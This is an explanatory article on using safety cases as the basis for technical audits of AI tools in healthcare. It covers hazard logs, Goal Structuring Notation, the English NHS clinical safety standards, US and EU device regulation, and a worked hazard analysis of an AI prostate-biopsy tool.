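# Safety Cases as a Basis for Technical Audit of AI Systems in Healthcare

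## What a safety case is and what a technical audit does with it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The practice began in the nuclear industry and spread to oil platforms, railways and military equipment. In healthcare, developers and hospitals now write safety cases for software, including artificial intelligence (AI) programs that have learned from past patients' records to read scans or recommend doses. In a technical audit, people who are not responsible for the system check its records, data and behaviour against stated claims. The safety case supplies those claims and the developer's grounds for them, so auditors know both before they examine any test files.

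### Hazards, risks and the hazard log

Safety engineers use the words "harm" and "hazard" in narrow senses. Harm is injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient. For example, a hypothetical tool might check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and move suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. The obvious hazard is that the tool fails to flag an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. Harm occurs if, for instance, the patient gets worse while the image waits. Engineers keep the two terms separate because many such misses would hurt nobody, since the radiologist might reach the image in ten minutes anyway.

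Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, gives the usual formula for risk, the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, but adds that risk is not an objective truth that can simply be calculated. It depends too much on things that are hard to quantify, such as how staff will really use a tool. A risk control is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or its consequences less severe. The developer of the X-ray tool could make it flag images more readily, which would reduce misses. The hospital could require a radiologist to read every unflagged image within four hours, which would make each miss less dangerous without changing how many there are.

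The hazard log is the maintained record of each hazard, its causes, its risk controls and its risk rating. Under the supplier requirements in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, it must track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or timestamps so that readers can trace updates. The log does not establish that it is complete or that the controls are sufficient, so the safety case must include an argument for both.

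A safety case also has to define "safe enough". British high-hazard industries use a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six industries and found the principle in all of them, but found no shared equivalent in healthcare, where decisions about risk often depended on individual judgement. Whoever writes a medical safety case therefore has to state and defend a criterion for acceptable risk, and an auditor should look for that criterion early.

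The safety case is the argument together with all the evidence behind it. A safety case report is the document that sets out the argument and summarises the evidence at a given time, such as the release of version 2. Many writers use one term for both. For example, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the most capable general-purpose systems, describes safety cases as reports. An auditor who follows this usage may receive only the summary and none of the test data.

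### Claim, argument and evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, divides a safety case into three elements in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, the machines that deliver fluids and drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or of some part of it. Evidence is information such as test data, analysis or expert opinion. The argument is the reasoning that links the two. For the X-ray tool, one small piece of a safety case might run:

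- Claim: the tool flags at least 95% of this hospital's X-rays that show a collapsed lung.
- Argument: the test images came from the hospital's own scanners and recent patients, and radiologists labelled them without seeing the tool's output, so the result is a fair guide to daily use.
- Evidence: a test report in which the tool flagged 291 of 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung, or 97%.

The test report shows only that the tool flagged 291 of these 300 images. The argument extends that result to future patients, and an auditor should challenge this step by asking, for example, whether the 300 images included patients in intensive care, whom radiographers often X-ray lying down. With a sample of 300, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.4% to 98.4%, so the true rate could be slightly below the claimed 95%. The claim therefore goes a little further than the evidence, even though the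 test was conducted honestly and the arithmetic is correct.

### Drawing the argument

A real safety case can contain hundreds of such steps, which are hard to follow in prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, uses diagrams to show how claims break down into sub-claims and tie to evidence. The Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes the reference text, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is called a goal and drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a group of lower goals supports the one above. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence, and a context node fixes the scope or the meaning of terms. Ovals represent justifications and assumptions, and the author deliberately leaves assumptions unsupported. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy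 marks a line of argument that is undeveloped.

In an example diagram, a rectangle at the top of the page contains goal G1, "The risk from missed collapsed lungs is acceptable." A line with a hollow arrowhead connects G1 to context C1 beside it, "Adult emergency patients at Hospital H, tool version 2.1." A line with a solid arrowhead runs down from G1 to a second rectangle, G2, "The tool flags at least 95% of X-rays that show a collapsed lung." A circle under G2 contains the evidence, Sn1, "Report of the test on 300 positive X-rays." G2 is a leaf claim, a claim at the bottom of the argument that rests directly on evidence.

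Even a four-node diagram can show a gap in the argument. If G2 is true, as many as one collapsed lung in twenty still goes unflagged, and nothing in the diagram covers those patients. The author could add a strategy under G1, "Argument over each risk control", and place G2 and a third goal beneath it: "A radiologist reads every unflagged X-ray within four hours." If the hospital has not yet collected any reading times, the author marks the new goal with a hollow diamond, so the auditor knows to examine it first.

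Two of SCSC's rules are useful to anyone checking such a diagram. The first forbids loops, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly. The second is that a context applies to everything beneath the goal it is attached to. Given C1, a test on children or on version 1.9 of the tool can count as support for G2 only if the author argues that its results carry over. SCSC also warns that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

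### From reactors to hospital software

The nuclear industry was the first in Britain to adopt safety cases. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences that carried a duty to produce a safety case. Other industries followed after their own disasters. Sujan and colleagues trace the offshore oil requirement to the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform explosion of 1988. The King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988 changed how the railway industry assessed risk. Privatisation then split the network among many companies, which prompted the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994. The Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its procurement standard, Def Stan 00-56, in 1996.

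These changes reflected a shift from prescriptive to goal-based regulation. Prescriptive rules list which risks a company must control and how, whereas under goal-based regulation the authority sets a goal and the company has to show that it has met it. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, point out that prescriptive rules suit established, well-understood systems and go out of date quickly where technology moves fast. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic about safety, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. Regulators adopted safety cases because they seemed plainly sensible, without measured proof that they prevent accidents.

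Healthcare adopted safety cases late. Hospitals have traditionally judged safety by counting errors and injuries, but The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) cautions that a low count may be due as much to luck as to design. In 2004 a report for the National Patient Safety Agency found that the English health service's huge computerisation programme had neither formal risk assessment nor a clinical safety management system. The health service then drew on defence and industrial practice to write two standards that call for a safety case. These are now DCB0129, for manufacturers, and DCB0160, for the organisations that use their products.

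In the United States, problems with infusion pumps led FDA to recommend safety cases. FDA received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps between 2005 and 2009. Manufacturers had reported some of the faults as "unknown", and later analysis traced many of those to design problems that could have been corrected during the design process. FDA's guidance, drafted in 2010 and finalized in 2014, recommended, but did not legally require, that manufacturers submit their safety information as a safety case.

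### Kinds of audit and degrees of independence

To most clinicians, "audit" means clinical audit, which compares the care patients received with an agreed standard. A clinical audit might show that radiologists read 80% of emergency X-rays within an hour when the target was 95%, but not whether the AI tool, the staffing or a broken scanner caused the delays. A technical audit examines the tool itself. The auditor compares the hazard log with incident reports, traces test images back to their source and runs the model on images it has not processed before.

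Conformity assessment determines whether a product meets requirements set by a law or standard. Certification is an outside body's formal statement that it does. Both usually concern the product in general, so the X-ray tool could hold a valid certificate even if nobody had tried it on Hospital H's scanners. A technical audit of a safety case uses the claims in the case as its criteria, and these can be as local as the four-hour reading rule. A developer's internal review may use the same files and tests as an audit, but the reviewers answer to the people who built the system.

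The literature uses the term "audit" more loosely. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) recommends exploratory analysis of a model's errors, tests on subgroups of patients and adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. All three are techniques for a technical audit. But the paper treats auditing as a joint responsibility of users and developers, and tests run by a developer's own team are a form of internal review.

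Independence comes in degrees. Standards bodies distinguish between first-party checks, which an organisation makes on its own work; second-party checks, which a customer or user makes on a supplier; and third-party checks, which are made by someone with no stake on either side. Britain's railways used a second-party system, in which the company that controlled the track reviewed and approved the train operators' safety cases. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes between independent people, departments and organisations, and requires more independence as the possible consequences get worse.

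The same people can fall into different categories depending on whose safety case they examine. A hospital's engineers are second-party auditors when they examine a manufacturer's safety case and first-party reviewers when they examine the hospital's own. A consultancy that hopes for repeat business from the manufacturer is only nominally a third party, so whoever commissions the audit should ask who pays, who chose the scope and who can hold back the findings.

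### Why an auditor wants the argument

According to Sujan and Habli, there are more than a thousand standards for medical devices, and regulators use several hundred of them. Many cover one specific hazard, such as electrical safety. A manufacturer can comply with each standard and supply a certificate and a test report for every one without explaining how, together, they show that the product is safe for the patients concerned. A safety case provides that explanation. Sujan and Habli compare it to the discussion section of a research paper, where the researchers interpret their results and admit the limits. A checklist also falls short, because it records that the developer did certain things but not whether they worked.

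A safety case also makes the burden of proof clear, because, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the system is assumed to be unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. The auditor can then check each step of the argument, asking what the author meant each piece of evidence to prove and whether it does. FDA's advice to pump manufacturers suggests some specific things to check. It recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, and a trace from every hazardous situation to at least one control that someone has tested in the final design. FDA's reviewers also compare the arguments with reports from pumps already on the market.

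An example from the pandemic shows the value of explicit assumptions. In *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models*, Habli, Sujan and colleagues (2020) redrew in GSN part of the reasoning behind an Imperial College report that informed British policy. (Safety cases are one type of assurance case; others argue for security, fairness or another property.) The modellers had assumed that 30% of hospitalised patients would need critical care, meaning invasive ventilation. This was a significant overestimate, partly because "critical care" in many other countries also covers gentler breathing support. Outsiders could check the assumption because the modellers had listed it openly. It would have been much harder to find if it had appeared only in the code.

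### Where medical AI strains the method

Engineers traditionally specified the software in a pacemaker or an infusion pump tightly so that it would behave predictably, and an analyst could check that specification for hazards. A model that learned from data has no such detailed specification. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examine AI Clinician, an experimental system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It takes 48 features from the patient's electronic record and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, in four-hour steps. Its developers trained it to avoid deaths, without specifying good treatment for every situation. Some fluid loss never reaches the electronic record, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who, as any doctor at the bedside can see, already has too much.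 An auditor would not find that hazard in the specification, and because the model is opaque, examining its internals would not help much either.

Keeping a clinician in charge does not remove the difficulty. Habli and colleagues argue that the clinician either works out the treatment independently, in which case the system adds little, or accepts advice without being able to check it. In both cases, assurance has to cover the software and the clinician together, and testing the model alone covers only part of that.

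Performance also varies between hospitals, because the scanner, patient mix and staffing levels can differ from those in the test. Habli mentions hospitals that rely too heavily on a tool to make up for a staff shortage. A sound result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about another until someone argues that the two are alike in relevant ways. Researchers at York have developed a method, AMLAS, for building the part of the argument about the trained model, but each hospital still has to supply the part about its own conditions.

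A safety case can become outdated while the system is in use. Retraining the model on new data may change its behaviour even though the product name stays the same, which is why context C1 in the X-ray example included a version number. Even without retraining, doctors adapt to the tool and treatments change. Habli, Lawton and Porter conclude that nobody can fully establish the safety of such a system at the design stage, and they call for assurance to continue during use.

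## Who requires a safety case and who audits it

The English health service's standards call for two safety cases for each digital tool, one from the manufacturer and one from the organisation that uses it, but the service has no system of outside audit for either. In the United States and the European Union, outside reviewers examine the manufacturer's file before most AI medical devices go on sale, but the manufacturer rarely has to write that file as a safety case. An auditor therefore needs to find out early which documents should exist and who can grant access to them.

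### The two English standards

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, GP practices, social care providers and other organisations that deploy their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, throughout development a manufacturer has to run a clinical risk management process proportionate to the product, keep safety documents and have an appointed clinical safety officer. Care providers have matching duties under DCB0160. Each organisation appoints its own clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety who oversees the risk management work.

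The standards cover not only medical devices but any product that "provides electronic information for health and social care purposes", which includes both the X-ray tool and a program that drafts a doctor's notes. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) points out that later NHS guidance narrowed this to products that affect patients' direct care in real time or close to it. The original specification has no such condition. A hospital that follows the later guidance might leave a tool that ranks patients for next year's screening invitations off its list of systems, so an auditor should ask which definition the hospital used before relying on that list.

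Following each standard produces three main documents: a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The plan sets out who will do the work and how much risk the organisation will accept. Guidance that accompanies the standards includes a sample risk matrix, which many organisations copy. It combines five levels of severity with five levels of likelihood to give a risk rating from 1 to 5. An auditor will usually find the definition of "safe enough" in the plan, and should check that somebody chose it for this product.

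A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but every care provider has to write its own. The two kinds depend on each other because the manufacturer cannot carry out some risk controls itself. For example, the manufacturer may list "a radiologist reads every unflagged X-ray within four hours" as a control on missed collapsed lungs, but only Hospital H can arrange the staffing. If the hospital's log omits that control, both sets of documents can look complete even though nobody is responsible for the control. An auditor who has both logs can find this gap by comparing them line by line.

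Neither clinical safety officer is an independent auditor, since each works for the organisation whose case they oversee. Oskrochi and colleagues think officers need the confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase or a software release, as data protection officers do. They also report that officers typically receive 9 to 12 hours of training before they qualify, much of it online. An officer's signature therefore shows that a clinician took responsibility for the document, but is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

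### How binding the standards are

The standards are less binding in law than NHS England suggests by calling them mandatory, or Oskrochi and colleagues by describing them as a legal requirement. The current versions, both from 2018, are information standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and NHS England says that bodies with a health and care function must continue to "have regard to" them. In English public law, that means a body must take the standards into account and needs a good reason to depart from them, but departing from them is not automatically unlawful.

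Parliament has since created stronger powers by replacing "have regard to" with "must comply", in force since 7 July 2025, and by allowing the duty to extend to IT providers, in force since 5 February 2026. Neither change has altered the legal force of the 2018 versions, although NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers. For now, an auditor who finds no deployer's safety case should report that and say whether the hospital recorded a reason, but should not conclude from that evidence alone that the hospital broke the law.

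A contract can impose a firmer duty. The NHS's checklist for buying digital products, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, includes DCB0129, and a hospital can make compliance a condition of purchase. The contract may also determine whether the hospital's auditors can see the manufacturer's hazard log and test data or only the safety case report. Whoever commissions an audit should read the contract before agreeing the scope.

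NHS England is reviewing both standards. Between January and July 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and all named AI governance among the critical gaps. Participants also found current compliance checks insufficient and asked for clearer consequences for non-compliance. Many wanted stricter requirements for riskier products, in tiers like those for medical devices. The *National review* consultation (2026) was then open to manufacturers and users from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England has promised to report on the responses and propose an approach to the revision, but it appears to have published no outcome by early December 2026. The government plans to abolish NHS England through the bill covered by the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* impact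 assessment (2026), so another body may take over the review.

### How many safety cases exist

Nobody keeps a national register of safety cases. To count them, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests in February and March 2025 to 239 NHS organisations: 187 hospital, community and mental health trusts, 10 ambulance trusts and 42 integrated care boards, which plan local services. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of those said how many digital tools they were using, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one product in one organisation, so a product used by 50 trusts counts 50 times.

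The researchers called a deployment fully assured if the organisation held safety case reports under both standards. Some organisations answered only part of the request, so each result rests on a different subset of the deployments:

| Safety case reports held | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Both manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
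| Deployer's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The paper's figure of more than 10,000 tools without documented assurance is an extrapolation to all 14,747 deployments. The organisations that supplied the relevant data reported 5,982 such tools. That is still a large number, and organisations that could not answer because they had no central register are unlikely to have better documentation than the rest.

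The median organisation had fully assured 25.6% of its deployments. The overall share is slightly lower because organisations with hundreds of tools weigh more heavily in it. Thirteen organisations reported full assurance for everything they used, and 16 reported none. But these rates depend on what each organisation chose to count. Trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 tools, and one respondent thought the standards applied only to its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). A high rate may therefore reflect a narrow definition, since a trust can fully assure five systems much more easily than 500.

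The study covers all digital health tools and gives no separate figure for AI, so it cannot be used to tell whether AI products do better or worse than other tools. It also counts whether reports exist, not how good they are. Oskrochi and colleagues mention safety cases that were lightly edited templates, copies from other organisations or documents that nobody had updated after the system changed. The share with a sound safety case may therefore be well below 17.3%. Two of the four authors provide paid clinical safety services, so their recommendations should be read with some care, though the counts came from the NHS organisations themselves.

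The danger posed by the missing documents is disputed. A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that the risk was probably lower for old systems that had run for many years without trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues answer with the example of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. In one supplier's version, a mistake in mapping medical codes produced wrong scores for seven years before anyone found it, affecting at least 260,000 people. Years of use without reported problems are good evidence against faults that staff would notice, such as a crash, but weak evidence against plausible but wrong numbers, which are the kind of error an AI tool is likely to make.

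### Why so many are missing

The same researchers went back to the free-text answers and to previously unpublished staffing data. In BMJ Group's August 2026 summary of their analysis, the totals of 14,848 tools and 211 responding organisations are slightly higher than in the original paper, but the rates of assurance are almost the same.

Organisations had an average of one full-time-equivalent clinical safety officer, with 1.3 in trusts and 0.4 in integrated care boards. The written answers suggested that even these figures were too high, because most officers did the work alongside another job. Eleven organisations had made the work part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse. The earlier study found a mean of 107 tools per trust, so at 1.3 officers per trust, each full-time officer would have about 80 tools to assess and keep under review.

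The researchers identify four causes that make one another worse: poor understanding of the standards, immature governance, ineffective assurance processes and treating the safety officer's job as an extra duty. The original study gives examples of each. One organisation did not ask for DCB0129 documents during procurement because it thought suppliers should provide them by default, and then did not record whether they had. Another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or during further development.

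These explanations are plausible, but they come from short written answers to a legal request, without interviews or follow-up questions, and hospitals had an incentive to blame a shortage of time or records. The proposed remedies include creating a tiered career path for safety officers and having the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, help regulate compliance. The second remedy would give the Commission a regular duty to ask for the safety case, which no outside body in the country has at present.

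### Device law and the National Commission

AI products that count as medical devices must also comply with UK device law, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* explains that manufacturers must document evidence against essential requirements for the product's intended use. They do not have to present this evidence as a safety case. An outside "approved body" checks the evidence for products in the higher risk classes, while manufacturers of most products in the lowest class declare compliance themselves. Much medical software in Great Britain has been in that lowest class. A conformity mark is separate from a DCB0129 safety case, and an auditor should not accept one in place of the other.

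In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission to advise on how these rules should change for AI. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer a call for evidence tend to have a complaint or a stake, so the figure is weak evidence of general opinion.

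The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its central conclusion, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), is that regulation and assurance must become more "proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". The press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main proposals. New models would be authorised in stages, starting under close supervision, and devices would be monitored continuously in real use. The public could look up safety information on a particular device, including adverse incidents, and MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers.

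The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance commits the government to act but does not by itself put a new duty on manufacturers or hospitals. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps: draft guidance by December 2026 on how to manage changes to AI devices, a consultation in 2027 on how to classify them, and a full timetable by spring 2027. MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches on real products. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on surveillance after products reach the market.

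The classification consultation may matter most to auditors because, if more AI software moves into a higher class, an outside body will have examined more of these products before a hospital's auditor arrives. At present an auditor often has a test report from before the sale and a few local incident reports. Continuous monitoring should also produce performance data from actual use, but somebody in each hospital will have to collect and read those data. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said when the report came out that the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale. Her doubt is fair, given that each organisation has about one safety officer.

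### The United States

In 2014 the FDA recommended safety cases for infusion pumps, but it has not extended that recommendation to AI devices as a class. Manufacturers who want to write a safety case can use TIR38, a technical information report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, an American standards body. The report, first published in 2014 and revised in 2019, explains how to organise the results of ordinary device risk management into an assurance case. Following it is voluntary.

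Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which broadly means that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. FDA reviewers read the manufacturer's risk analysis, software documents and test results. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA also asks for a description of the model and its training data, results for relevant groups of patients and, in some cases, a plan for monitoring performance. These documents cover much of the evidence a safety case would contain. But reviewers judge whether the new device compares well enough with an older one, and a manufacturer can show this without arguing that the product is safe enough in a particular hospital.

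FDA also inspects manufacturers' quality systems. Since February 2026 its rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems, and inspectors can now ask for internal audit reports that the old rules generally let companies withhold. An independent auditor has no such power, and one working for a hospital may see little beyond the short summary that FDA publishes of most 510(k) submissions, unless the contract provides for more.

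The United States has no national counterpart to DCB0160, so a hospital does not have to write a safety case for its own use of a tool. Certain decision-support programs also do not need FDA review. The law excludes them from the definition of a device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The auditor may find no regulatory file for such a program, and should test early whether clinicians can actually review the basis in the time they have.

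### The European Union

In the European Union, outside checks are mainly the job of notified bodies, organisations that national authorities appoint to assess devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually belongs to a class that needs a notified body's certificate. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical documentation. It returns at least once a year and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years. For middle-risk classes, it examines the documentation of only a sample of products, so a product can have a certificate even though no assessor has read its file.

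The technical documentation includes the intended purpose, a risk analysis, test results, a clinical evaluation and a plan for surveillance after sale. It must also show how the product meets each general safety and performance requirement in the Regulation. Manufacturers often do this in a table that lists each requirement beside a reference to a document. The table helps an auditor find evidence, but often leaves out the reasoning that links the evidence to the requirement.

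The EU's AI Act adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It classifies a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment, and it makes the new checks part of that assessment. Hospitals also have duties, including human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs, but the Act does not require them to write a safety case.

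The original Act applied these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest, and in spring 2026 the Parliament and the member states' governments both backed 2 August 2028 as a fixed date. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act under which most requirements would no longer apply directly. Anyone planning an audit should therefore check the current text of both laws and should not fault a manufacturer for lacking AI Act documents that are not yet due.

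### Auditing without a safety case

Where no safety case exists, a device file still contains many of its parts. An auditor can start by sorting them:

| Part of a safety case | Nearest document in a device file | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Intended purpose and instructions for use | Whether this hospital uses the product that way |
| Hazard log | Risk management file | Which hazards come from local staffing, equipment and routines |
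| Evidence | Test reports and clinical evaluation | Which claim each result supports |
| Argument | Table of legal requirements and a conclusion on benefits and risks | Why the results together make the product safe enough here |

The situation in the last row causes the most trouble because the auditor has no stated claims to audit against. For example, an auditor might test the X-ray tool on intensive care patients and learn afterwards that the manufacturer never meant it for them. One remedy is for the auditor to draft a short list of claims from the file and ask the manufacturer and the hospital to correct and confirm it in writing before any testing begins. The auditor should not go on to write the missing argument, because they would then be judging their own work and the audit would lose much of its independence. The auditor should report a refusal to confirm any claims as a finding.

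### A standard written for auditors

BS 30440, a validation framework for the use of AI within healthcare that the British Standards Institution published in 2023, offers another basis for an audit. It is a specification, so it consists of requirements an assessor can check. The requirements cover the product from the first idea through development, validation and deployment to monitoring in use. They address performance, clinical benefit, safe integration into clinical work, ethics and fair results for different groups of patients.

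The standard is voluntary. A manufacturer can assess itself against it or hire an outside assessor, and a hospital can ask for conformity when it invites bids. The standard is useful to an auditor working in a country with no equivalent of DCB0129, or on a product that falls outside device law, because both sides can read the requirements in advance.

Like other lists of requirements, BS 30440 lets a manufacturer meet each item without arguing that the product is safe enough for particular patients. The makers of the X-ray tool could satisfy an assessor on validation, but a deployer would still have to argue in its safety case that Hospital H's radiologists read the unflagged images soon enough. An auditor with access to both the standard and the safety case can use the standard to look for subjects the safety case omits, such as how the tool performs for a group of patients nobody tested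 it on, and then use the safety case to judge how much each omission matters.

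## From clinical workflow to safety argument: a prostate cancer tool

Paige Prostate Suite is a commercial AI program that looks for cancer in digital images of prostate biopsies. Three NHS trusts in England tried it on real cases in the Articulate Pro study, which began collecting data in June 2022. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025), by Jia, Verrill and colleagues, uses one trust's experience to build a deployer's safety case. It starts with a map of the laboratory's work and ends with a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige, the developer, and Clare Verrill led Articulate Pro. They knew the tool and the laboratory well but were not independent of either, so their ratings still need an outside check.

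A pathologist diagnoses prostate cancer by examining thin slices of tissue that a clinician has taken with a needle. Paige's detection module labels each scanned slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide it marks the single point most likely to contain cancer, called the focus, and it can fade out the tissue it classes as benign, which leaves a map of the suspicious areas. A grading module then estimates the length of the tumour and its Gleason score, which describes how abnormal the cancer's growth pattern looks. Scores normally run from 6 to 10, and cancers with higher scores tend to grow and spread faster. (A third module looks for cancer around nerves, and the safety case leaves it out.)

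The developers trained the detection module only on the overall diagnosis for each slide, without outlines of the tumours. The tool's accuracy in labelling slides is therefore weak evidence that it also locates tumours correctly.

### Mapping the work around the tool

Jia and colleagues began with the clinical workflow, because the way people and other software use a tool can create hazards even when the tool works as designed. The laboratory processes the tissue, stains it and scans the slides. Paige analyses the slides with the standard stain, and its results stay hidden until the pathologist clicks an "AI button". If the detection module finds suspicious tissue, the grading module also runs. The pathologist then decides on the diagnosis and sends it to the clinician.

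A technical map showed how data moved between computer systems. The hospital did not want Paige to have direct access to patients' identities, so its laboratory information system, the database that tracks specimens and reports, removed the identifying details before sending a slide. Another program translated messages between the two systems. When the results came back, the hospital had to link them back to the right patient. That step existed only because of a local privacy requirement, so a developer in New York could hardly have analysed it in advance.

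Of the three trusts, one connected the tool through its laboratory information system, another through a specimen-tracking system, and the third by exporting images to the cloud each day. The published safety case covers only one trust, so an auditor at either of the others would need a separate technical map.

Sitting beside a pathologist for an hour is also worthwhile, to see whether the map matches practice and especially when people click the button. The FDA cleared the detection module only as a second read, in which pathologists make up their own minds before they look at the output. The British mark also allows a concurrent read, in which the output is available throughout, and the hospital's map shows this kind of read. Tests of the tool as a second reader provide little evidence of how pathologists behave when they can see its answer first.

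### Finding hazards with guidewords

To find hazards, the team used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which adapts a method from the process industries. Analysts take each flow of information in turn and use five guidewords to ask how it could depart from what the designers intended. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which applies SHARD to a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays, defines the guidewords in terms of a service. "Omission" means the service never arrives, and "commission" means it arrives when nobody needs it. The service can also arrive "early" or "late", or have the wrong "value", which Jia and colleagues call "incorrect".

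A team with clinical, machine learning and safety backgrounds applied the words to the clinical workflow and listed eight hazards:

| Hazard | Guideword | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Omission | The tool labels a slide with cancer as not suspicious |
| H2 | Commission | The tool labels a benign slide as suspicious |
| H3 | Incorrect | The label is right, but the focus falls on benign tissue |
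| H4 | Incorrect | The label is right, but the map marks only part of the tumour |
| H5 | Incorrect | The label is right, but the map marks benign tissue as well as the tumour |
| H6 | Incorrect | The label is right, but the map marks only benign tissue |
| H7 | Incorrect | The label is right, but the Gleason score differs from the pathologist's |
| H8 | Late | The output arrives late |

The wording of H7 avoids calling the tool's score wrong, because experts often disagree about Gleason scores and more than one can be reasonable.

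SHARD depends on its users' imagination, so an auditor should look most closely at the guidewords they interpreted narrowly or set aside. Omission strictly means no output at all, but Jia and colleagues used it for false negatives and placed slides that the tool never analysed under H8, as a kind of delay. That is harmless if the pathologist notices that the output is missing, but dangerous if an unanalysed slide looks on screen like one where the tool found nothing suspicious. An auditor can check this in a few minutes with a slide the system cannot read.

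The team marked "early" as not applicable because, in their view, early output has no practical meaning here. But Stefanakos and colleagues point out that a service can be early relative to other events, not only the clock. In that sense, Paige's output is early whenever pathologists see it before forming an opinion. Jia and colleagues discuss the danger that pathologists will come to trust the tool and look less carefully, and they mention the AI button as a partial safeguard. But they don't list over-reliance among the eight hazards, so it has no rating and isn't part of the safety argument.

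The omission matters because pathologists do follow wrong advice. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, a study of a different tool, pathologists missed the diagnosis in 35 of 920 AI-assisted reviews, and the model was also wrong in 19 of those. Those 19 errors came from only six cases, and in four of those cases pathologists found the cancer when they worked without the tool.

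### Why a wrong slide need not mean a wrong diagnosis

The tool assesses individual slides, but the pathologist bases a patient's diagnosis on several. In the hospital that Jia and colleagues describe, the laboratory cuts three sections from each block of tissue and spreads them over two slides. The pathologist uses the slides to reach a finding for each sampled part of the prostate, then combines those findings into one diagnosis. If the tool misses cancer on one slide, the other slide or another sample may still reveal it.

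One patient in the study had a Gleason 7 cancer in specimen 3. The tool also flagged a benign but inflamed slide from specimen 5, but this false alarm did not change the diagnosis. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) gives a similar example from an earlier test of Paige. The tool missed cancer in five biopsy cores, but four came from patients with cancer in another core, and the fifth came from a patient already under surveillance for a small tumour.

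Some patients have much less of this protection. When a man's only tumour is a tiny area on one slide, no other slide can reveal the cancer if the pathologist misses it there. Grading is also vulnerable to a single error, because this hospital reports the highest Gleason score from any specimen as the score for the whole case. If the pathologist accepts one score that is too high, it can become the patient's overall score.

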